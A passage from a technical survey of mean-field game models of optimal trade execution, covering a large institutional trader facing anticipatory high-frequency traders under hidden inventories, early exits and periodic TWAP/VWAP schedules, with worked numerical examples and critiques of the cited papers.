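The coefficients are g0 = 0, g1 = −λ0/(2a), g2 = −λ/(2a) and g3 = θ/(2aβ). With symmetric noise, the first three satisfy the equations for the p's exactly and fail only the final conditions, and the formula for g3 is accurate as long as the noise fades well before the close. The large trader's h2 drops out of the equation for p1, because p1 + λ0 is then zero. The timing of the institution's remaining sales doesn't matter to the small traders, as long as it finishes selling before the close.

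Allowing for the small traders' reaction makes the large trader sell faster at the start, whereas in the two-date market it made the large trader sell less at date 1. In that market, the large trader's early sales prompted the small traders to sell short. Here, the small traders respond to the shares it has not yet sold, because past sales are already reflected in the price.

Firoozi (2019), in *Mean Field Games and Optimal Execution Problems*, solves a related market model with the same method. The traders choose how quickly to change their trading rate, so the rate cannot jump, and there are two groups of high-frequency traders, one selling and one buying. Firoozi adds to each trader's own variables the ones that trader needs to predict the price. The large trader needs the small traders' averages, and a small trader needs those averages and the large trader's variables. Each trader then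 has a standard optimisation problem, and the consistency conditions connect these problems.

### Why the strategies nearly work for finitely many traders

Huang and colleagues prove that with N small traders the mean-field strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and that ε goes to zero as N grows. Such proofs have separate cases for a deviation by the large trader and a deviation by a small trader. Nourian and Caines had worked through both cases for a general class of games in *ε-Nash Mean Field Game Theory for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2012).

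Suppose first that the large trader deviates while N small traders keep to their rule. In the general theory of 2012 this case is easy, because the large player affects the small players' costs but not their positions. In the trading model their positions change too, because their rule depends on Q0. But the rule is linear, so the average of N small traders obeys the same equation as the average of infinitely many, whatever the large trader does. The two averages can differ only in their starting values, by an amount of order 1/√N when initial holdings are random. The large trader has already optimised against that equation, so this small difference limits what it can gain by deviating.

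When one small trader deviates, its trades have a permanent price impact of λ/N, and the average holding shifts by 1/N of the change in its own. The other traders react to the new average, which moves the price again. The proofs bound these repeated effects with *Gronwall's lemma*. By this lemma, if a gap never grows faster than in proportion to its own size plus a small disturbance, then over a limited time it stays within a fixed multiple of that disturbance. *Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Agents* (2022) applies estimates of this type to a game with linear dynamics. After one small player changes its strategy, the mean squared gap between the others' positions and their mean-field values is of order 1/N, so the typical gap is at most of order 1/√N.

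Let δ be the largest error in any trader's expected payoff from replacing the N-trader market with its limit. A deviation earns at most δ more in the finite market than in the limit, where no deviation beats the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy earns at most δ less in the finite market than in the limit. So no trader can gain more than 2δ by deviating. This argument requires δ to cover all deviations worth considering, including very fast trading. It can do so because the temporary cost a·v² does not shrink as N grows, so a trader who bought and sold at enormous rates would lose more through that cost than they could gain from an impact of λ/N.

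### A worked case

Jaimungal's first abstract already mentioned numerical results on how the seller changes its schedule and how the fast traders profit. Nakamura's experiments use provisional parameters that Nakamura chose. The trading day has length T = 1 and 200 trading times. The large trader starts with Q0 = 1 and the small traders start with nothing. In units of 10⁻⁵, the large trader has λ0 = 2, a0 = 1, Γ0 = 10 and φ0 = 20, and the small traders have λ = 2, a = 0.1 and Γ = 10. The small traders' temporary cost is therefore a tenth of the large trader's.

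The noise traders hardly matter with these numbers. Nakamura gives them the same permanent impact, θ = 2, and about one burst a day, with η = 0.2 and β = 100. Each burst totals η/β = 0.002 units, which is 1/500 of what the institution sells.

Nakamura finds that the large trader sells throughout the day at a declining speed. The small traders sell short at first and later buy back.

The size of these effects follows from the simple form of the crowd's rule, if we ignore the noise and the few shares left at the close. Without small traders, only the charge φ0 makes the institution hurry. It starts selling at 4.5 times the even rate and has sold half its shares after about 15% of the day. With small traders, it starts at 5.1 times the even rate, or 4.8 times if it takes their path of trades as fixed. It stays ahead of the schedule it would follow without them for about the first third of the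 day, then falls slightly behind. In the equation for h2, the small traders' reaction raises the effective φ0 from 20 to about 26.

The average small trader's short position is largest after about 14% of the day. The institution then has half its shares left, and buying back the crowd's short position would raise the price by as much as selling those shares would lower it. Under the rule, the small traders stop selling when these two effects cancel, λ0·Q0 + λ·E = 0, so the price has already fallen to its end-of-day level. It keeps falling for a while because the institution sells faster than the small traders buy back. The price is lowest when the institution has about a quarter of its shares left, and by then it has fallen roughly a tenth more than it will have by the end of the day. After that, the small traders' buying outweighs the institution's remaining sales and the price recovers.

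The institution's trading cost rises by nearly a quarter, from about 3.2 to 4.0 in the same units. Most of the increase comes from selling at lower prices, and a smaller part from selling faster. The small traders spend half of what they make from the price movement on temporary costs, as they did in the two-date market. In both cases, the gain from a position is proportional to its size and the cost to the square of its size, so at the most profitable size the cost is half the gain.

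These figures depend on the parameters, and Nakamura also varied them one at a time:

| Higher value of | Large trader's selling | Small traders' short position |
|---|---|---|
| a0 (large trader's temporary impact) | slower | larger, and closed more slowly |
| a (small traders' temporary impact) | slightly faster early, slower late | smaller |
| λ0 (large trader's permanent impact) | faster early, slower late | larger |
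| λ (small traders' permanent impact) | slower on the whole | smaller |

The last column is what we would expect from the crowd's rule. With a higher λ0, the unsold shares will lower the price further, and with a higher a0, more of them stay unsold for longer. A higher a makes every trade more expensive for the small traders. A higher λ leaves each of them less to gain, because their combined selling brings the price down to its final level sooner.

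The large trader's schedule is much less sensitive. When Nakamura raises or lowers a by half, the seller's curves are so close that a separate plot is needed to show the differences. With φ0 at 20, the institution is in such a hurry to sell that the small traders have little time to influence its plans. A more patient seller might react more strongly, but these experiments do not vary φ0.

Nakamura then replaces the large trader's strategy with two simpler ones, one that ignores all other traders and one that accounts only for the noise traders. The small traders still assume that the seller knows about them. The equilibrium strategy sells fastest at the beginning, but in the second half of the day the seller who accounts only for the noise traders has the fewest shares left. The small traders build their largest short position against the seller who ignores everyone. Nakamura compares holdings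 rather than profits, so the results do not show how much an institution would save by taking the small traders into account.

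## A large trader whose inventory is hidden

The high-frequency traders of the previous section know exactly how many shares the institution has left. In a real market, they would have to infer this number from orders and prices. The institution itself may not know the exact number either, for example if several branches trade for it and their reports contain errors. To model this, Dena Firoozi and Peter Caines added the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity observed with errors, to Minyi Huang's 2010 theory of games with one large player.

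### When the average itself is random

In a game with only small players, the players' shocks are independent, so the random part of the average shrinks as the number of players grows. The average becomes a fixed curve that everyone can compute in advance. As Firoozi and Caines (2018) point out in *ε-Nash Equilibria for Major Minor LQG Mean Field Games with Partial Observations*, small players in such a game have no need to observe anyone else. A large player changes this because all the small players respond to it. A shock to the large player moves them in the same direction, so its effect does not average out. The average then depends on what happens to the large player, and the small players need to observe more than their own states.

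Huang solved the problem for linear equations and quadratic costs by treating the average as one more variable. Let z0 be the state of the large player, z that of one small player and z̄ the small players' average. The controls are u0 and u. If each state is a single number, the equations are

dz0 = (A0·z0 + B0·u0 + F0·z̄) dt + D0 dW0,

dz = (A·z + B·u + G·z0 + F·z̄) dt + D dW,

where the capital letters are constants and the W's are independent sources of noise. The large player minimises the expected value of ∫(P0·z0² + R0·u0²) dt plus a final penalty, and each small player has a cost of the same kind with weights P and R.

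Now guess that the average follows

dz̄ = (Ā·z̄ + Ḡ·z0) dt.

The small players' shocks no longer appear in this equation, but the large player's shocks still enter through z0. The coefficient Ḡ measures how strongly the crowd responds to the large player's state.

With this guess, the large player has an ordinary one-player problem with two variables, z0 and z̄. Let M be the matrix with rows (A0, F0) and (Ḡ, Ā), and let b be the column (B0, 0), because the large player controls only z0 directly. Its best control is

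u0 = −(B0/R0)·(Π11·z0 + Π12·z̄),

where the symmetric matrix Π solves the Riccati equation

Π′ + Π·M + Mᵀ·Π − Π·b·bᵀ·Π/R0 + P̃ = 0

backwards from the final penalty. P̃ has P0 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The top left entry of the equation reads

Π11′ + 2A0·Π11 + 2Ḡ·Π12 − B0²·Π11²/R0 + P0 = 0.

The crowd's response enters the large player's optimisation through the term 2Ḡ·Π12. A change in z0 moves the average at the rate Ḡ, and Π12 measures how much that movement matters to the large player. The g1 term in the previous section's equation for h2 arises for the same reason.

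A small player needs three variables: its own state, z0 and z̄. It substitutes the large player's rule for u0, solves a Riccati equation of its own and obtains a control of the form

u = −(B/R)·(p1·z + p2·z0 + p3·z̄).

Averaging the small players' equations under this control must reproduce the guess, so the consistency condition is

Ā = A + F − B²·(p1 + p3)/R and Ḡ = G − B²·p2/R.

As in the previous section, all the equations have to be solved together, and the outcome is a feedback equilibrium.

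Nothing so far proves that the average must follow a linear equation. Firoozi and Caines cite a later derivation by Firoozi, Jaimungal and Caines that reaches Huang's solution without assuming a linear equation for the average. In 2013, Nourian and Caines extended the theory to nonlinear games, where the average alone does not describe the crowd.

### An institution, sellers and buyers

Firoozi and Caines first applied the theory to a market in 2016, with an institution and high-frequency traders all selling. *An optimal execution problem in finance with acquisition and liquidation objectives* (2017) adds a second group of high-frequency traders who want to buy. Unlike the small traders of the previous section, who start with nothing, these high-frequency traders have small orders to fill. They can still take advantage of the institution's sales, since their trading rule responds to the institution's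 state.

Firoozi gives the full equations. The institution's holding Q0 and trading rate v0 follow

dQ0 = v0 dt + σ0 dW and dv0 = u0 dt.

The control u0 is the acceleration of trading. The noise in the holding represents errors in what the institution's branches report, and the small traders' holdings contain similar noise. Trades have the same permanent and temporary impact on the price as before. Since the trading rate v0 cannot jump, the price at which the institution trades can serve as a third state variable. The institution's income is minus the integral of this price times v0 over the day. The integrand is a product of two state variables, so it fits the quadratic form that Huang's method requires.

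As in the previous section, the institution wants cash and takes a deduction for leftover shares. Its cost also includes penalties on the squares of its holding, trading rate, acceleration and execution price. The price penalty is strange for a seller. Firoozi explains it as a wish to avoid very high execution prices, which makes sense for a buyer. The penalty is mathematically useful, though, because income is the trading rate times the execution price, which can take either sign, and large enough penalties on both factors keep the cost from becoming negative.

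The average of the small traders consists of six numbers, three for the sellers and three for the buyers. The institution therefore works with nine variables and each small trader with twelve, however many small traders there are.

The model's assumption that every trader sees a separate price with its own independent noise is hard to defend. Firoozi attributes the noise to differences in how quickly traders receive data, but gaps caused by such delays should soon close. In the model, the gap between two traders' prices keeps growing, with a standard deviation of σ·√(2t) after time t.

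### Estimating another trader's estimate

When the institution does not know its exact holding, it has to trade on an estimate. Anyone predicting its sales must therefore estimate both the holding and the institution's own estimate of it.

An example with invented numbers, in which nothing moves, shows the difference. Before looking at any data, everybody expects the institution to hold 5 million shares, with a standard deviation of 100,000. The institution's records have an error with a standard deviation of 50,000. The best estimate moves from 5 million towards the recorded figure by the fraction

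100,000²/(100,000² + 50,000²) = 0.8.

A small trader has a less accurate source, with an error of 100,000, so its fraction is 0.5. If the source indicates 5.2 million, the trader estimates the holding at 5.1 million. It also expects the institution's records to show 5.1 million on average, but knows that the institution will move its estimate only 0.8 of the way towards them. The trader therefore expects the institution's estimate to be 5.08 million, and it needs this number to predict the institution's orders.

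In the market the quantities keep changing, and the Kalman filter repeats this kind of correction at every moment. Take again a state z0 that is a single number, and leave out the crowd. The large trader observes

dy0 = C0·z0 dt + noise

and updates its estimate ẑ0 by

dẑ0 = (A0·ẑ0 + B0·u0) dt + K0·(dy0 − C0·ẑ0 dt).

The first part is what the large trader would expect without new data. The last bracket is the difference between the new observation and what the trader expected to observe, and the gain K0 determines how much weight that difference gets. K0 is proportional to the current variance of the estimation error. That variance solves its own Riccati equation, which runs forwards from the start of the day, while the equations for the trading rules run backwards from the close.

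The large trader acts on its estimate, with a rule u0 = −L·ẑ0. Inserting the rule and the observation gives two linked equations:

dz0 = (A0·z0 − B0·L·ẑ0) dt + noise,

dẑ0 = [K0·C0·z0 + (A0 − B0·L − K0·C0)·ẑ0] dt + K0·(observation noise).

To a small trader, the large trader's estimate ẑ0 is another hidden variable that follows a known equation. The small trader observes the large trader's state z0 with errors of its own and runs a second Kalman filter on the pair (z0, ẑ0) to estimate both. It must know how accurate the large trader's data are and what rule the large trader follows, but it does not need to see the data.

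In the full market, each trader also estimates the small traders' average. Firoozi gives everyone a noisy observation of that average, because without it the filters might not settle to a bounded error. A small trader then tracks its own state, the institution's state, the average, and the institution's estimates of its own state and of the average, 21 numbers in all.

Hidden information does not change the formula for trading. The error of a Kalman estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate itself, so the expected square of a state equals the expected square of its estimate plus the error variance. Trading affects only the first term. By this *separation principle*, as engineers call it, each trader can solve its problem as if the estimates were exact and then use them in the resulting rule. The error variance adds a cost that no trading rule can reduce.

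### Where the chain of estimates stops

With finitely many traders, the small traders estimate the institution's estimate, the institution estimates their estimates of it, and so on without end. This happens because each small trader moves the price a little, so the institution wants to predict that trader's trades, which depend on what the trader believes. Everyone then has an infinite list of beliefs to track, and Firoozi and Caines describe the finite problem as open.

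With infinitely many small traders, no single one affects the large trader, so the large trader needs to know only its own state and the small traders' average. The large trader does affect each small trader, so a small trader needs to estimate both of these quantities and also the large trader's estimates of them. Firoozi and Caines conclude that no further layers of estimates about estimates are needed.

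This argument has a weak point. The crowd's average trading depends on the average of the small traders' estimates. Their separate observation errors cancel, but the estimates can still all be wrong together, for instance when the traders have not yet recognised a shock to the institution. Firoozi and Caines include this common error in the equation for the average, correcting an omission in earlier work by Caines and Arman Kizilkale. They then argue that its expected value is zero for every trader, whatever that trader has observed, because the shocks and the observation errors are independent, which lets them drop it from all the filters.

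Independence is not enough for this, because a trader's observations contain the shocks as well as the errors. In the example above, the small trader estimates the holding at 5.1 million. It expects the other small traders' sources to indicate 5.1 million on average too, but each of those traders will move its estimate only halfway from 5 million to what its source indicates. The small trader therefore expects their average estimate to be 5.05 million and their average error to be 50,000 shares. To predict how the crowd will trade, it would have to track the crowd's average belief. The others would have to do the same, so the chain continues.

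The problem remains as the number of traders grows, but it shrinks as their information improves. If the small traders' sources had an error of 10,000 instead of 100,000, the expected average error would be about 2,000 shares. Firoozi and Caines's strategies are therefore best understood as an approximation for a market in which the small traders observe the institution well.

The same step makes the institution plan as if the crowd's estimates were correct on average, so it sees no advantage in selling in a way that the small traders would be slow to recognise. Institutions presumably hide their orders to gain that advantage. The model can describe how traders act on imperfect information, but it cannot measure how much an institution saves by keeping its inventory secret.

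### Five million shares

Firoozi simulates an institution with 5 million shares to sell at a starting price of 35 dollars. Each small trader wants to sell or buy 5,000 shares. When all states are observed exactly, the institution sells gradually and has 28,520 shares left at the close, about 0.6% of its order. A typical small seller sells 4,974 shares and a typical small buyer acquires 5,004. When the states are hidden, the estimates follow the true paths closely.

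That success is unsurprising because very little is hidden. The noise coefficient is 0.05 for both the institution's holding and the observations. The institution starts with 5 million shares, and by the close the accumulated noise in its holding has a standard deviation of 0.05 shares. A trader that observes the holding directly can estimate it to within about two shares by averaging its readings over a thousandth of the day. The published plots also show only how well each trader estimates its own state. They omit the small traders' estimates of the institution, which are the new element of the theory. Firoozi and Caines again use accurate observations in a separate, abstract example with 100 small players, where the observation noise coefficient is one-thirtieth of the shock coefficient.

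The simulation is also of little use for studying anticipatory trading. Its permanent impact coefficients are λ0 = λ = 2·10⁻⁸, so the institution's entire sale lowers the price by 10 cents. If all the small traders sold 5,000 shares, they would lower it by one hundredth of a cent. By comparison, the independent price noise alone separates two traders' prices by about 93 cents at the close. The small traders' effect on the institution, which was half the problem in the earlier models, is negligible here.

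Some of the incentives are also artificial. The penalty on the squared price is so large that when a small seller sells one more share, the resulting drop in its own price is worth another 35 dollars to it, as much as it receives for the share. The institution's deduction for 28,520 unsold shares is about 2.2 billion dollars, although its whole position was worth 175 million. Presumably the penalty on acceleration keeps it from selling the rest, but Firoozi does not report the weight of that penalty.

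The simulation shows that one can compute the strategies and filters for a market with these two groups. Firoozi does not compare costs with and without the small traders, or with visible and hidden inventories.

### Small traders who leave early

High-frequency traders can leave before the close. In *A Hybrid Optimal Control Approach to LQG Mean Field Games*, Firoozi, Pakniyat and Caines (2018) let each small player choose when to stop. There are again two groups, and the large player may switch once from one set of equations to another. They had applied the idea to the market a year earlier, in a model where a small trader who leaves no longer incurs the running penalties but must settle the rest of its order at once, at a price that gets worse as the remaining amount grows.

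To see how a player finds its stopping time, take a single state z and suppose that stopping costs Γ·z². The player can stop now or wait an instant dt and then stop. If it uses the best control in the meantime and there are no shocks, waiting changes its cost by

(P + 2A·Γ − B²·Γ²/R)·z² dt.

The player should wait while the bracket is negative and stop when it becomes positive. (In one place, Firoozi's thesis has a plus sign before the last term of this test, but the stopping condition used elsewhere in the thesis has a minus sign.) For example, if A = 0, B = R = Γ = 1, and the running penalty rises as P = 2t, the bracket is 2t − 1 and the player stops at t = 0.5.

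The size of z does not affect when a player stops, because z² multiplies the whole bracket. All players with the same coefficients therefore stop at the same time, regardless of their history, and others can calculate that time in advance. When the state consists of several variables, the bracket becomes a matrix. The stopping time is then independent of the path only if waiting is better than stopping for every combination of the variables before that time and for none after it. This requires all entries of the matrix to reach zero at the same time, which happens only in very special cases.

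Firoozi and colleagues also state the result for games with shocks, provided that an exit leaves the noise in the remaining variables unchanged. They consider the corresponding condition very unlikely to hold in nonlinear games. But even in the simple example, shocks make the stopping time depend on the path, because waiting adds an expected cost of D²·Γ dt that is not multiplied by z². A player whose state reaches zero at t = 0.2 should stop immediately, because it can do so at no cost, while waiting until t = 0.5 would expose it to new shocks. The common stopping time is exact only without shocks, and is a reasonable approximation when they are small.

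Each exit changes the equations for those who remain, so the players also have to work out the order of exits. Firoozi and colleagues work backwards from the last phase, in which the large player is alone, and solve its Riccati equation back from the close. For each group that could have been the last to leave, they look for a time at which the stopping condition holds. They then repeat the search in the preceding phase. If several sequences of exits meet the conditions, they compare the resulting costs, including the cost if nobody leaves. In the market only two full sequences are possible, sellers first or buyers first.

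The test probably never produces an exit in that market, because all the coefficients and weights in Firoozi's version are constant. The part of the matrix that concerns a trader's own rate, holding and price therefore stays the same all day and cannot turn from negative to positive. The coefficients do vary over time in the abstract numerical example, which has 50 small players in each group, but the market version has no numerical example.

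An exit also has an odd effect on prices there, because the permanent impact λ applies to the average trading rate of the small traders who are still present. If half of them leave, each remaining trader has twice the weight in that average, so its trades move the price twice as far. Keeping a trader's impact the same would require dividing by the original number of small traders throughout the day.

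## A large trader who follows a timetable

The institutions in the last two sections could choose how fast to sell. A broker who sells for a client often has less freedom, because the client asks for a particular schedule and judges the broker against it. Under one common schedule, TWAP (time-weighted average price), the broker sells equal amounts at equal intervals. Under another, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), the broker sells more at the times of day when the market is usually busier. Both can create a regular pattern that other traders learn to predict. Chen and colleagues model a large trader with a periodic schedule and small traders who know it. Every trader in their model must end the day with no position.

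### Trading by the clock

Trading is usually heaviest near the open and the close, but it also follows much finer patterns. Chen and colleagues cite several studies of these patterns that prompted their model. Heston, Korajczyk and Sadka (2010) divided the trading day into half-hours and found patterns in returns and volumes that recur from one day to the next. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found that messages to the market peak a few milliseconds after the start of each second. Wu, Zhang and Dai (2022), two of whom also worked on the mean-field model, found cycles of seconds and minutes in a large panel of American and Chinese stocks. Hansen, Kim and Kimbrough (2024) found cycles within the day in cryptocurrency markets.

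Chen and colleagues suspect that institutions' schedules are one cause of the periodic pattern in trading. A computer that has to spread an order over the day will naturally trade at fixed intervals, such as at the start of every minute. The model cannot test this because it takes the periodic schedule as given, but it can show how far the pattern spreads to other traders and whether their reaction strengthens or weakens it.

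### Two problems and two response maps

Most of the set-up comes from the 2019 model of Huang and colleagues. Without the noise traders, its price equation is

dS = (λ0·v0 + λ·m) dt + σ dW,

and the temporary impacts are again a0 and a. Let R(t) be the number of shares that the schedule would leave unsold at time t. The large trader minimises the expected value of

a0·∫v0² dt + φ0·∫(Q0 − R)² dt − λ·∫(Q0 − R)·m dt.

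The φ0 term penalises any departure from the schedule, early or late. The last term compares the large trader's proceeds with those of the schedule: if the small traders are selling, m is negative, and every share held beyond the schedule loses value. The large trader's own permanent impact does not appear, because its cost of λ0·X²/2 is again the same for every timing. (When Chen and colleagues first state this cost, the a0 term has the wrong sign. Their version for finitely many traders has the right one.)

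A small trader minimises the expected value of

a·∫v² dt + φ·∫q² dt − ∫q·(λ0·v0 + λ·m) dt.

It wants to be short while the price falls, but unlike in the 2019 model, it is penalized by φ for holding a position during the day. A strict requirement that Q0(T) = 0 and q(T) = 0 replaces that model's closing penalties.

Two response maps define the equilibrium. The first takes any path of the small traders' average rate m and returns the large trader's best path v0. The second takes any path v0 and returns the small traders' equilibrium path m, for which their best responses average to m when they all expect m. An open-loop equilibrium is a pair of paths in which each is the response to the other. The two replies in the two-date market were maps of this kind, but the maps here act on paths over a whole day of trading.

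The large trader thus treats m as fixed, unlike the institution in the 2019 model. Chen and colleagues also decided against a commitment equilibrium, arguing that small traders could exploit any publicly announced plan.

### An unknown value at the close

A standard way to solve the large trader's problem uses an *adjoint variable* p(t), the value to the large trader of holding one more share at time t, measured relative to the market price. For a seller p is usually negative, since an extra share is one more to get rid of. The best trading rate is v0 = p/(2a0), and p changes according to

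dp = [2φ0·(Q0 − R) − λ·m] dt + Z dW.

The holding Q0 starts from a known value and runs forwards in time. The equation for p normally runs backwards from a known value at the close. Since p determines how Q0 moves and Q0 appears in the equation for p, the two form a coupled *forward-backward stochastic equation*. The process Z, which is also unknown, determines how p responds to news, so that the solution never uses future information.

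With a penalty Γ0 on leftover shares, the value at the close would be p(T) = −2Γ0·Q0(T). A hard deadline is the limit as Γ0 goes to infinity. The leftover Q0(T) then goes to zero, and the formula no longer determines p(T). The equations therefore have conditions on Q0 at the start and end of the day, and none on p.

Chen and colleagues get around this by writing p = −A·Q0 + B, where

A(t) = 2·√(a0·φ0) / tanh(√(φ0/a0)·(T − t)).

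A becomes infinite at the close, growing like 2a0/(T − t). The trading rate therefore contains the term −Q0/(T − t) near the end, which means selling the remaining holding evenly over the remaining time. This guarantees that the large trader finishes on time. The holding shrinks in proportion to the remaining time, so A·Q0 stays finite. The other part, B, goes to zero at the close, so it has the known final value that p lacked. The same substitution works for the small traders.

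The method comes from earlier games without a large trader. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Portfolio Liquidation* (2018) proves that such a game has a unique solution even with a hard deadline, and that games with finite terminal values approximate it. *Portfolio Liquidation Games with Self-Exciting Order Flow* (Fu, Horst and Xia, 2020) deals with the same unknown final value in a market where the players' trades trigger further orders.

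Traders who face only a hard deadline can still make round trips. *Mean-field liquidation games with market drop-out* rules out round trips by requiring each player to leave the market as soon as its position reaches zero. Under that rule, small traders who start with no position could not exploit a large seller.

### When the theorem applies

To prove that an equilibrium exists, Chen and colleagues multiply the interactions between traders by a number between 0 and 1. At 0, each trader has a separate problem with an explicit solution. They then show that a solution for one value of the multiplier yields a solution for a slightly higher one, and that these steps do not shrink, so a finite number of them reaches 1. The equilibrium is unique.

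The steps work only if permanent impact is small compared with temporary costs and the penalties on positions. Chen and colleagues state this condition with three auxiliary constants. Eliminating them leaves

λ0²/a0 + λ²/(a·(1 − λ²/(16·φ0·a))) < 16·φ,

together with λ² < 16·φ0·a. The small traders' penalty φ has to be large enough to restrain them, so the theorem does not cover a crowd that pays nothing for holding positions, like the one in the 2019 model. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments the left side is 0.125 and the right side 0.16. With φ at 0.0075 instead of 0.01, those experiments would fall outside the theorem too. An equilibrium may still exist there, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

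The random terms turn out to matter less than the method suggests. News about the price has an average of zero and drops out of everybody's expected cost, and the schedule is fixed in advance. If we replace all the random paths by their averages and set Z to zero, the equations still hold, and since the solution is unique, this must be it. The large trader's path and the small traders' average path are therefore fixed from the start. Each small trader works off its own difference from the average holding like a lone Almgren–Chriss seller, in proportion to sinh(θ(T − t)) with θ = √(φ/a). The equilibrium then reduces to two ordinary equations,

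a0·Q0″ = φ0·(Q0 − R) − λ·m/2,

a·E″ = φ·E − (λ0·v0 + λ·m)/2,

where v0 = Q0′ and m = E′.

Chen and colleagues show that in a market with N small traders, the large trader can gain at most 2λTκ/√N by leaving the mean-field strategy, where κ is an upper bound on the expected value of ∫v0² dt. This result covers only deviations that satisfy the bound κ, which rules out extremely fast trading.

### A schedule that rises and falls

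In the simplest experiment, the large trader has 10 shares to sell in 10 units of time and is scheduled to sell at the rate 1 − cos(2πt). The scheduled rate is zero at the start of each unit of time and twice the average in the middle. The small traders start with no shares. The coefficients are λ0 = 0.01, λ = 0.005, a0 = a = 0.001, φ0 = 0.1 and φ = 0.01, which Chen and colleagues chose for illustration and did not estimate from market data.

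Without small traders, the large trader reproduces only 72% of the schedule's swings, because trading at an uneven rate costs more. The exact fraction is φ0/(a0·ω² + φ0), where ω = 2π is the frequency of the cycle.

Chen and colleagues prove that when small traders are present, the holdings on each side split into a periodic part, which repeats every cycle, and a trend. The large trader's holdings also include a straight-line part, from selling at a constant rate. The large trader has a trend part only because the small traders affect the price, and the small traders have a periodic part only because the large trader affects it.

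The small traders' trend is a short position that they hold for most of the day. The large trader's sale of ten shares over ten units of time lowers the price by 0.01 per unit of time. A short position of s shares therefore earns 0.01·s per unit of time and incurs a penalty of 0.01·s², so the best size is s = 0.5, or 5% of the large order. As in the two-date market, a small trader's shares are measured in units N times smaller. The equations above imply that the small traders build 90% of this position in the first twentieth of the day and buy most of it back in the last tenth. The large trader responds by starting to sell at more than twice the speed it would otherwise choose, but it slows down so soon that it is never ahead of where it would otherwise be by more than about 0.25% of the order.

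The periodic part depends on when it pays to be short. The price falls fastest when the large trader sells fastest, in the middle of each cycle. To have their largest short position at that moment, the small traders must sell fastest a quarter of a cycle earlier. They also push the price down themselves, and each wants to sell before the others do, which moves their selling earlier still. From the equation for E, they are ahead of the large trader by

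1/4 + arctan(λ·ω / (2·(a·ω² + φ))) / (2π)

of a cycle, and the swings in their trading rate are

(λ0·ω/2) / √((a·ω² + φ)² + (λ·ω/2)²)

times as large as the large trader's. With the numbers of the experiment, the lead is 0.30 of a cycle and the ratio is 0.61. The small traders sell fastest a fifth of the way through each cycle, when the large trader is still speeding up, and buy fastest when it is slowing down.

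Fast cycles are much harder to exploit. If the schedule ran ten times as fast, the small traders' swings would be only 8% as large as the large trader's, because temporary costs would absorb most of the gain from building and closing positions so quickly. For the same reason, the large trader's own swings would be only about 2% as large as the schedule's. How far copying spreads the very short cycles in the trading records therefore depends on how much it costs traders to reverse a position within seconds.

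### What the small traders cost

Chen and colleagues repeat the experiment with two other schedules. The TWAP schedule sells one share at the end of each unit of time, except that it sells half a share at the start of the day and half at the end. The VWAP schedule starts fast, slows down until t = 7 and then speeds up again. Its cycle lasts half a unit of time until t = 3 and a whole unit after that, to imitate real trading volumes. In every case, the large trader also loses λ0·X²/2 = 0.5 through its own permanent impact, which the table leaves out.

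| | Cosine | TWAP | VWAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trader's profit without small traders | −0.0126 | −0.0250 | −0.0137 |
| Large trader's profit with small traders | −0.0368 | −0.0504 | −0.0412 |
| Large trader's cost against the schedule, without small traders | 0.0136 | 0.0500 | 0.0140 |
| Large trader's cost against the schedule, with small traders | 0.0130 | 0.0477 | 0.0138 |
| Small traders' profit before the holding penalty | 0.0475 | 0.0491 | 0.0521 |

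With the cosine schedule, the small traders nearly triple the part of the large trader's loss that depends on timing. They add about 5% to the whole loss, which includes the 0.5 that doesn't depend on timing. The loss grows because their short position of 0.5 lowers the price by 0.0025 for most of the day, and the large trader sells almost all of its 10 shares at the lower price.

The small traders' periodic trades account for only about 4% of what their price impact costs the large trader. The rest comes from the steady part of the sale, which they would exploit just as well if the large trader sold at a constant rate. Disrupting the periodic pattern would therefore not help the large trader much as long as everybody knew the size of its order.

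The small traders gain twice as much as they cost the large trader. Their gain is λ0 ∫E·v0 dt and the large trader's loss is λ ∫E·v0 dt, where λ0 is twice λ here. Traders outside the model, who take the other side of these trades, must bear the difference.

Judged against its schedule, however, the large trader does slightly better with small traders than without them, because they also reduce what the schedule itself would have earned, by 0.0253 in the cosine case. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the interaction reduces everybody's costs is true only of the cost they define. The client still receives less money, and would not notice the loss by comparing the broker only with the schedule.

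### How much calmer the market becomes

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the cosine schedule, the small traders never enlarge the periodic price swings. In the experiment, the small traders reduce these swings by 11%. They buy during much of the time when the large trader sells fastest, which offsets part of its impact. The large trader also flattens its own cycle by 6%, selling somewhat more at the edges and less in the middle.

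There is no such proof for trading activity. The combined rate of the large trader and the small traders swings by 0.672, which is 6% less than the 0.717 without small traders, but this reduction depends on the coefficients. The small traders' cycle is shifted by almost a third, so it neither simply adds to the large trader's cycle nor cancels it. With a smaller λ, the small traders would compete less with each other and trade more. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that if λ were below about 0.0037 and everything else were unchanged, the combined rate would swing more than without small traders. The increase reaches 18% as λ approaches zero.

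The other two schedules give similar results. With TWAP, the combined rate swings 4% less. Chen and colleagues report that the price swings also shrink by 4%, from 0.239 to 0.230. But these numbers are about a hundred times too large for a price in this model. The 0.239 matches the swings in the large trader's holding when it trades alone, and those swings would move the price by only 0.0024. With VWAP, the two main cycles become weaker in both the price and the combined rate.

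The combined rate also differs from the trading volume that the empirical studies measure, because it subtracts purchases from sales, while volume counts both. In the cosine experiment, the small traders are active twice in every cycle, once selling and once buying. In the middle of the day, the main cycle in total volume would therefore be 6% weaker than without small traders, and a new cycle would appear, half as long and about a quarter as strong.

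## A slow large trader among fast small ones

The institutions in the continuous-time models above could trade at every instant, like the small traders. Real institutions usually send a limited number of orders, and a fast firm has plenty of time to act between them. Cheng and colleagues model this difference in speed with a mean-field game in which the large trader trades only at K fixed dates, while the small traders trade continuously and know the date and size of every large order in advance. They find that small traders who dislike holding positions can make the large order cheaper, but this result depends on a detail of the price at which the order fills.

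### Orders at fixed dates

The large trader buys in their experiments, so the account here follows a buyer. For a seller, every sign reverses. The large trader buys ξ1, …, ξK shares at the dates t1, …, tK, and the orders add up to X. It fixes all of them at the start, because Cheng and colleagues assume that it is slow to process information as well as to trade. Each order ξ raises the price by λ0·ξ at once. Between orders the price follows

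dS = λ·m dt + σ dW,

where m is again the small traders' average rate. This rate also has a temporary impact of b·m on everybody's execution price. A small trader with rate v pays S + b·m + a·v per share. The large trader pays S + b·m + a0·ξ, where S already includes the permanent impact of the order itself.

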